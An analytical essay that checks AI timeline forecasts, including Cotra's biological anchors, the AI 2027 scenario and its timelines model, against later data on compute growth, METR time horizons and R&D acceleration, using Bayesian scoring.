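Her category was broader than core algorithms, though. Better training data and methods that make fuller use of the chips also reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example covering all three. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The post attributes a factor of about 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of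 the hardware and 8 to better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is a hundredfold over seven years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

The split is a rough guess, and its author disclaims expertise in training language models. If physical computation grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, 14 years at a factor of 1.9, and 18 years at a factor of 1.3. So even if Cotra's 30% was right, the faster growth in physical computation would bring her date forward to about 2038 if it continues.

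Crox expects financial limits to slow the growth in computation around 2030, when the data centers for a single company's next generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Cotra built a similar slowdown into her model, but placed it in 2025.

### Does the repaired model give 2030?

Alexander's account of Crox's result is not quite accurate. Alexander reports that when Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, it predicted AGI in 2030, which matches what many people now expect. This is probably the most impressive claim in the defense of biological anchors, because it suggests that the method was sound and needed only better data.

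Davidson kept Cotra's basic comparison between the effective compute available and the amount required. He added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that can do part of the work of AI research speed up further progress. In his model, AI systems gradually become able to do more tasks, first 1%, then 20%, and eventually all of them, and he estimated how much more effective compute each stage would take. With its original settings, the model reached full automation of the economy around 2040.

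Crox made two changes. He raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 to about 12 times a year, using Epoch AI's data. He also added his own estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already do, which was 2.5% of the tasks, weighted by their economic value. These are the dates that the model gave for full automation:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
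| New growth data only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The measured data moved the date by five or six years, to the mid-2030s. The estimate of current automation moved it by eight years on its own. The 2030 figure is an average over scenarios that use both changes, with different assumptions about how soon growth will slow.

The 2.5% has such a large effect because it replaces the model's estimate of how much computation full automation requires. Crox put the best systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six more orders of magnitude. A system that can already do 2.5% of tasks is a little past the start of that range, so full automation should take about 2 × 10³² operations, compared with Davidson's original figure of 10³⁶.

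There is little evidence for the 2.5%. Crox cited interviews with people in the field and tests in which AI systems matched researchers on tasks that took half an hour to four hours. He concluded that anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In his most cautious scenario, which uses 1%, a longer path to full automation and much slower growth, the date is about 2035. His most aggressive scenario had AI systems doing every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen.

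The new requirement also differs from Cotra's in that it comes from judging how far present systems have to go, rather than from biology. She used brains and evolution because no system in 2020 was good enough to extrapolate from. Her method of measuring progress in effective compute and dividing the remaining distance by the speed is still in use. It has done well, but it was easier than working out the requirement.

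### Credit for a model repaired afterward

If a forecast fails and somebody later finds inputs that would have made it succeed, whether the model deserves credit depends on where the new inputs come from. Epoch AI measured the growth of computation from records of training runs, without reference to any date for AGI. When a number like that improves a forecast, it is some evidence that the model's structure was reasonable. Crox chose the 2.5% in early 2025, when many people around him expected AGI within a few years. He may have judged it well, but we can't rule out that those expectations influenced his estimate.

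A model with this many uncertain inputs can produce a wide range of dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. The most important reason was that she now thought automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, which requires less than automating all of science. She also put more weight on short horizons, allowed for feedback from AI to research, and corrected the starting price of computation. She did not list faster algorithmic progress among the main reasons, and she barely corrected her estimate of it, which was the forecast's largest error. A reader replied that newer data suggested a doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years.

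Cotra acknowledged pressures both for and against such a revision. She wrote that changing her mind too much would make her earlier work look unreasonable, but that most of her social circle already believed in short timelines. For two years, people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early.

The repaired model has not passed a test against an outcome either. Its date of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but that opinion rests on much of the same evidence about growing computation and improving systems. A better test would be to fix the model's inputs now and check whether effective compute and the share of research that AI systems can do match its projections over the next few years.

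### The critics, six years on

Yudkowsky's main objection, discussed earlier, was that we can learn nothing from brains about the computation an AI would need. He also noted that the report put AGI about 30 years away, as forecasters tend to do whatever the year. *Bio Anchors* reproduces Alexander's paraphrase of the debate, in which the report's defenders reply that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years too, so it hadn't simply added 30 years to the present. Cotra's later forecast fits that reply, since the median had come down to 18 years away by 2022.

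Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly didn't make. Cotra had asked when people could afford to build transformative AI by training one huge model with 2020 methods, without claiming that they would build it that way. Epoch AI's guide suggests treating the result as a soft upper bound on the date, because researchers might find a cheaper method first.

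The two sides disagreed less on this point than they seemed to. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either current methods would succeed quickly or people would discover better ones in the meantime. Alexander thinks the first has happened and gives him credit for the reasoning. The credit should be modest, because I. J. Good's generation also had reasons to expect AGI early, but Yudkowsky was right about which way to correct the error and didn't need a growth rate to work that out.

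The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model essentially rested on one assumption, that the price of computation would keep falling as described by Moore's law. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and this second point turned out to matter more. Alexander concludes that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that its author may have spent her time on the others.

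The most practical criticism came in 2022 from Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and he called the model overconfident because it treated variables such as algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values rather than distributions". The earlier table shows the difference this makes. Someone in 2020 who thought rates of 30% and 200% a year were equally likely would have had two crossing times, 30 years and 16 years. Without knowing which rate was right, they would have given about half of the probability to dates centered on the mid-2030s.

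The 2026 LessWrong reply to Alexander uses the evolution anchor to illustrate its case against averaging. This anchor assumes that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at any time. Alexander had argued that the implausible high and low anchors cancel out, and that the model gives nearly the same date if we keep only the most plausible one. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens, and argues that nobody should trust such an economist even if the middle of the forecast looks sensible.

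Alexander is right about the median, which stays in the medium-horizon row if we delete the lifetime and evolution anchors. But deleting them does change the tails. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance to dates before 2030, and up to five of those eight percentage points came from the lifetime anchor, which she considered much too low. Much of the probability she gave to the dates some people now expect therefore came from an anchor that few people believed.

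The anchors are rival hypotheses, at most one of which is roughly right, so their average is only as good as the list. If they were six noisy measurements of one quantity, averaging would cancel some of the noise, and the more precise ones should count for more. The economist David Roodman raised a related concern in an April 2020 review of the draft. His main criticism, as summarized in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

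### Were reasoning models the paradigm shift?

Yudkowsky had also predicted that a new way of building AI would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Since 2024, companies have trained models to reason at length before answering, which improves results by using more computation when they answer. According to the LessWrong reply, this is exactly the kind of change he had in mind. The reply says that each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, whereas GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4 and was still far more capable.

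Alexander acknowledges a sudden acceleration in time horizons around 2024 but doesn't think it is a new paradigm. Reasoning models are still Transformers, and companies still train them with enormous amounts of computation. He expects the effect to be small on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

I'd lean toward neither reading being provable, because the model has no clear rule for what counts as algorithmic progress.

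Longer reasoning can let a system reach a given ability with less training computation. A defender of Cotra's framework can count this as an improvement in algorithms, while a critic can call it a break with the old trend. The framework would be easier to test if Cotra had specified in advance which discoveries would not fit it.

Cotra's effective horizon is how long a network waits for feedback during training. It differs from the time horizons that researchers now measure, which describe how long a task a trained system can complete. Alexander treats the effective horizon as an early version of these time horizons, and concludes that Cotra's shortest anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra put GPT-3's effective horizon at about one second, and if systems that learned mostly from such quick feedback can now work for hours, that seems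 to favor the short-horizon anchor. Moving from 10³⁵ operations to 10³² would bring her date forward by seven or eight years at her original growth rate.

### Scoring the date itself

The headline forecast has not resolved, but we can already calculate its score for each possible outcome. The model's probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and Cotra put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

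As a baseline, take a forecaster who also gives 78% to the years from 2020 to 2100 but spreads it evenly, at just under 1% a year. She agrees with Cotra about whether transformative AI will arrive this century and has no opinion about when. The last column shows how many bits Cotra gains or loses against her on the log score:

| Arrival | Cotra | Flat baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 8% | 9.75% | −0.29 |
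| 2030 to 2035 | 7% | 5.85% | +0.26 |
| 2036 to 2049 | 32% | 13.65% | +1.23 |
| 2050 to 2099 | 31% | 48.75% | −0.65 |
| 2100 or later, or never | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Cotra's forecast will have scored slightly worse than one that assumed no knowledge of the timing if transformative AI arrives before 2030, and slightly better if it arrives in the early 2030s. It scores substantially better only for dates between 2036 and 2049. Even in the worst case, the loss is about two thirds of a bit, because she spread her probability so widely.

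Her 2022 revision gave about a 15% chance of arrival by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. It would score 0.9 bits better than the original for an arrival before 2030, 1.5 bits better for one between 2030 and 2035, and about 0.4 bits worse for any later date.

A flat baseline is hard to beat in one respect, because it uses Cotra's 78% for the century, and many people in 2020 would have given much less. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are a more realistic comparison. Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for spending, prices and algorithmic progress with their forecasts. They had expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. The result was a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, with a median around 2090. That version would score 1.4 bits worse than Cotra's if transformative AI arrived before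 2030, and 1.2 bits worse if it arrived between 2030 and 2049.

When asked directly, the superforecasters expected AGI even later. Their median probability of AGI by 2070, under a somewhat different definition, was 13%. If AGI arrives before 2050, their median forecast will have assigned that outcome less than a third of the probability that Cotra's model did.

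## AI 2027, checked by its pace

AI 2027 is much easier to check than Cotra's report because it described 2025 to 2027 in enough detail that readers could start comparing it with events within months of publication.

### A story and a separate model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. AI takes over coding completely in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, by the end of that year. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and co-author Scott Alexander later recommended small updates from imperfect forecasts.

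In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their most likely single year, but that their medians were "somewhat longer". A forecast can peak in one year and still put more than half of its probability on the many years after it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the story's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that a vague story is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine, even if each detail is unlikely.

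AI 2027's supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), gives probabilities for when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028. His own median was 2030, because he suspected that the model contained mistakes that made its estimate too early.

The model starts from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Horizons are much shorter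 at an 80% success rate. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

### Turning 2025 into a percentage

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The assessment gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The average pace was about 0.65.

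To turn this into a date, we divide the scenario's waiting times by the pace:

new wait = old wait / pace

In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in training computation and in the number of researchers, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

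AI 2027 has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of around 63 months after publication. If progress is a steady fraction of the scenario's pace, his median implies a score of about 37%. The actual score of 65% would disappoint someone who took the scenario as a prediction, but it means that progress was faster than Lifland seemed to expect.

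The assumption that real progress will stay at a steady fraction of the scenario's pace is a strong one. The scenario speeds up as AI starts to do research, so real progress could match its early months and never speed up, or start slowly and then overtake it.

### How the grade depends on the grader

The single figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, but AI 2027 predicted that a company would be worth that much in June. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software fixes, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

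That is about a fifth of the predicted rise. But a commenter in tdo's thread put the best score at publication at around 64%, and from there 74.5% would be half of the predicted rise to 85%. The first, higher starting point is close to the score OpenAI had announced for o3 before releasing it, so the grade depends on whether to count models that were announced but not yet released.

The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computation, where progress was mostly on schedule. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean score of 75% and a median of 84%. If the seven computation predictions had all scored exactly 100%, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce that mean. The forecasters preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66%, depending on whether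 they used means or medians. They argued that they were less uncertain about how much computation companies would have than about what AI would be able to do with it. Their choice seems reasonable, and it gave them a lower grade than weighting every prediction equally would have.

The choice moves the takeoff by about a year. These dates use the simple division, without the later allowance for slower growth:

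| Pace | Takeoff starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | spring 2028 | around the end of 2029 |
| 65% (authors' summary) | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% (mean of single predictions) | summer 2027 | late 2028 |
| 84% (median of single predictions) | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |

AI 2027's grade for coding time horizons depends on which prediction is used, because it shared a graph of the 80% horizon that did not come from its model. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. A critic pointed out the mismatch in June 2025, and Lifland publicly agreed. In August, a reader still compared GPT-5's 25-minute horizon with the four hours the graph showed for the end of the year, and mistook evidence against the graph for strong evidence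 against the model.

The lowest grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that uplift scored only 17% mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level. The group had published the scenario before METR released its randomized trial, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. AI Futures Project conceded that this "arguably" graded the scenario too harshly, since uplift had clearly grown during the year. But the original estimate was still wrong, and forecasters should lose some credit for misjudging the present.

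Most of the qualitative predictions were fairly accurate. As predicted, AI agents appeared as personal assistants but struggled to find users, while coding agents became useful despite being unreliable. The scenario gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months, but the top American companies were within about two months of one another. Some of the successes count for little. For example, the authors acknowledged that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

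An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It described the scenario as one month ahead of reality. A one-month delay after six months is a pace of about 83%, close to the median of the single predictions. Although "one month ahead" sounds much better than 65%, the two reviews disagree more about how to describe what happened than about what happened.

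### Did the 65% hold?

The grade rose during 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, summarized as 75%. If this grade and the earlier one were both right, progress between the end of 2025 and August 2026 ran at nearly 90% of that pace.

But the two grades cover different predictions. For the August grade, the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computation predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included the poor SWE-bench result, so dropping them probably raised the grade. The authors had reasons to drop predictions whose dates had passed, but because they did, we can't treat the change from 65% to 75% as a measurement of acceleration.

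The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists failures. The largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, where the chosen survey showed no progress. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had overestimated this kind of concern too. The scenario also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reports no sign of this. The best Chinese models were about four months behind, reasonably close to the predicted six.

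The forecasters also changed their own dates, pushing them back during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By August his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three used the same model with different inputs.

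The comparison changed sharply in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized the finding: Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which the scenario does not reach until five months later.

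By this measure, reality had gone from behind the scenario to ahead of it. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. The evidence also covers only one company and uses a measure of acceleration that differs from the uplift estimates in the earlier grades.

Measured time horizons, by contrast, are behind the forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The run of the April 2025 forecasting model that had looked so accurate a year earlier reaches about three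 work weeks at 80% success by the end of 2026.

If METR's estimate of a work week for GPT-6 Astra is also an 80% horizon, it is more than one and a half doublings short of the forecast, which puts actual progress about six months behind. The estimate is more likely to be a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. GPT-5's 50% horizon was five or six times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about seven hours and actual progress is more than a year behind the forecast.

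The 65% figure therefore did not hold, and no single percentage has replaced it. In the scenario, the measures moved roughly together, but by late 2026 one was well behind schedule and another appeared to be ahead.

### A growth curve that reaches infinity

The grading tests the scenario's pace, but not whether the separate timelines model was any good. The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), is about that model. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the model's code as well as its description.

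The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland guessed that the required horizon was ten years of human work, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic guessed a month and a half. They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

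With their middle estimates, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The next doublings take 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. Solving for the horizon H after t months gives

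H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

The horizon is about 24 hours after 22.5 months and becomes infinite at 45 months. Entering a date in 2030 produces a negative number with an imaginary part.

The starting horizon has no effect on when this happens. titotal points out that a system limited to a nanosecond of work would reach infinity on the same day. When a Reddit user changed the starting value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. If a forecast's most likely date barely depends on what AI can do today, that date comes mainly from the assumed shape of the curve.

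As titotal acknowledges, an equation that eventually fails can still be a good approximation for a while. But there must then be some other reason to use it. The forecasters argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also cited METR's finding that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, half the long-run figure. titotal doubted the first argument because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The shorter doubling time could equally be evidence of a faster but constant rate.

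A third argument supports the opposite of what the forecasters intended. They noted that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, the gaps between the early models were longer than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower than it looks on METR's graph.

The model also includes an assumed research speedup from AI, even in its "exponential" case, so that curve bends upward too. When titotal projected this speedup backwards as a check, it implied that research in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI was 3% to 30%.

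The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems, and then adds time for several further obstacles. The supplement describes fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to find this date, but titotal found that the code doesn't use the curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates, and the ranges differed from each other and from the curve's result.

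The forecasters also set the curve's ceiling, a score of 2.0, by judgment. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, the curve implied that AI had almost stopped improving. titotal did not believe this, and offered it as proof that such data can't reveal a ceiling. Lifland answered that a fit that levels off at 0.5 deserves no weight when existing solutions already score 1.0. The best AI score reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, so he was right to reject that fit. This supports his judgment about machine learning, which did not come from the curve.

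### Six curves through the same history

The first method used only 11 past measurements, and by titotal's count the full curve had at least six adjustable numbers. To show how little those measurements constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale and an explanation for any points it missed. The table shows when each curve reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder, and how it compares with what METR had measured by November 2026.

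| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% faster than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 | far too fast |
| AI 2027's superexponential, Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 | far too fast |
| Steady growth at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | slightly too fast |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 | slightly too slow |
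| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 | too slow |
| Leveling off at 10 hours | never | never | no leveling off so far |

A month and a half of work is about 250 hours. According to Todd's comparison, the 80% horizon in April 2026 was three hours, so the first two curves were wrong by a factor of about 80. They would have remained plausible only if they had been wrong by no more than a factor of a few. METR's long-run trend, which doubles every seven months, would have reached only about one hour by April 2026.

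If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since April, it will reach 1.5 months in early 2028 and ten years in early 2030. Both dates fall between those of the third and fourth curves. *Over eight months of progress in two* directly estimated the doubling time of the 80% horizon at three to four months.

The leveling-off curve is harder to reject than it looks. If the 80% horizon is now around seven hours, it is still below the curve's ceiling of ten hours, which titotal chose arbitrarily. But a curve of this kind should by now be growing at about a third of its original rate, and METR has found no such slowdown. The post *METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would slow from about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand a new kind of training, but a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

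Extrapolating the trend has been a cautious way to forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had joined METR, described her January 2026 forecast of a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. She gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. The November result put it at roughly 40 hours.

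All of these comparisons share the weaknesses of the measurements they use. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the system could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and the November update added more.

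The growth rate appears more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Even an error of that size would not make the two fastest curves fit the data.

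In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Among tasks of two to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. A system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth that made a superexponential curve look attractive may have come from systems crossing this range.

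A horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that, compared with horizons on METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on ordinary tasks inside AI companies. METR's November update included some work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. It is therefore hard to say what horizon would correspond to a superhuman coder, whichever curve is right.

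### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo under the critique on the day it appeared. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and agreed that the graph they had shared did not represent the model. They withdrew the argument about release dates. They accepted that it might be better to drop RE-Bench, since it was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time horizons.

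They did not accept that a model should contain only what the data can support. By 2025 there was almost no data on some important factors, such as AI speeding up AI research, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that they have no effect, which is also a guess. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve shape was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's gentler alternative less plausible. He thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks must be easier for an AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He calculated that even without built-in acceleration, the model would put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

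Both defended the model as the "least bad" available, but Lifland later agreed in a comment that its many free parameters were a reason to distrust it.

Before the critique, Lifland had already prepared an update that treated the 10% figure as uncertain and allowed the acceleration to begin later. The update moved the two methods' medians to 2029 and 2030, but still gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. titotal thought it was better in some respects, but objected that it added equations without checking them against past data.

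Lifland and colleagues later replaced the model altogether, and in August 2026 they reduced their reliance on time horizons. They gave two reasons, both similar to titotal's criticisms: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, where a speed-up of about 20 times would correspond to an automated coder. This threshold is clearer, but the data are much worse. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, after considering evidence that ranged from 1.04 in a METR study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

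### Why a flexible model gains little from fitting

titotal's six curves all fitted the history reasonably well, which was exactly why the fit was so unhelpful. What counts as evidence for a model is how much more probability it gave to the data than its rivals did. The ratio of the two probabilities is the Bayes factor.

Suppose one model gave 60% to the outcome that we observed, while another spread its probability evenly over ten possible outcomes and so gave it 10%. The Bayes factor is

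0.6 / 0.1 = 6

in favor of the first model. A reader who had considered the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of 6/7, or 86%. The first model could also have lost. It had only 40% left for the other nine outcomes, or about 4.4% each if it divided this evenly. If one of those had happened, the factor would have been 2.25 in favor of the second model.

Now suppose the second model has a dial with ten positions, and each position gives 60% to a different outcome and 4.4% to each of the others. Someone who sets the dial after seeing the outcome can report that this model gave it 60% too. But if she had no reason beforehand to prefer any position, the probability that her model gave to the outcome was

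0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.10

She is no better off than someone who spread the probability evenly from the start, and the factor of 6 against her still applies.

Fitting a model with many adjustable parameters to past data also risks overfitting, which means matching the random noise in the data along with the pattern. A curve with 11 parameters can pass exactly through almost any 11 points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict a twelfth. METR's researchers fitted a plain exponential to their data, and titotal agreed with that choice.

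The time-horizon grade of 1.04 for 2025 is only weak evidence about when a superhuman coder would arrive, because very different horizons are compatible with similar arrival dates. AI 2027's trajectory is a typical run chosen from those in which the model reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and it has an 80% horizon of about three weeks at the end of 2026. A trajectory at the scenario's speed in the authors' newer model has a horizon of about a year by then, and titotal's version of the original curve, with Jurkovic's inputs, reaches ten years.

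The scenario was much less flexible than the model. AI 2027 predicted $18 billion of revenue, while the AI Digest respondents, asked about a similar quantity, expected only about half of what the leading companies went on to earn. That prediction could easily have been wrong, so its success is better evidence of insight than curves fitted to past data.

By August 2026, Kokotajlo had estimated nearly the same date for an automated coder from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. He took this agreement as some reason for confidence, though he had guessed the key inputs for all three estimates. The authors mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that they might still have steered toward what they already believed.

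Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised them. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, so that outcome carries at least 4.6 bits of surprise. If METR's estimate is right, the evidence would now favor, by a factor of more than 6, a rival model that had given that outcome a 24% chance.

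Lifland and colleagues kept the model and discarded the runs that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median arrival date is February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Discarding runs is ordinary Bayesian updating if the model's structure is sound. But it would not correct a structural error, and a miss this large is some evidence of one. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

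## What early results say about forecasts not yet resolved

Most results so far are benchmark scores, revenues and growth rates from the past few years, but the forecasts people care about most are about AGI. An early result is evidence for or against a long-range forecast only to the extent that competing long-range views predicted different early results.

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI by 2030 and another doesn't expect it before 2050. Both also forecast a benchmark score for the end of this year. The first expects 42 and the second 38, and each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points. The score turns out to be 40.7, closer to the first forecast. The likelihood ratio, another name for the Bayes factor, is

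exp([(40.7 − 38)² − (40.7 − 42)²] / (2 × 12²)) = exp(5.6 / 288) ≈ 1.02

A reader who thought the two views equally likely should now assign the first a probability of 50.5%. Even a score of 60, far above both forecasts, would have produced a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If one view were right, she would typically need about 40 independent benchmarks like this one to reach 90% confidence in it, and benchmark results are far from independent. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 12, the same score of 40.7 would have given a likelihood ratio of 2.

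This may be why the AI Digest respondents with short and long timelines scored about equally well. Other groups' expectations differed more. According to Todd, events that AI company leaders predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months, whereas superforecasters expected much slower progress. Results like these do help a reader choose between views of the next few years.

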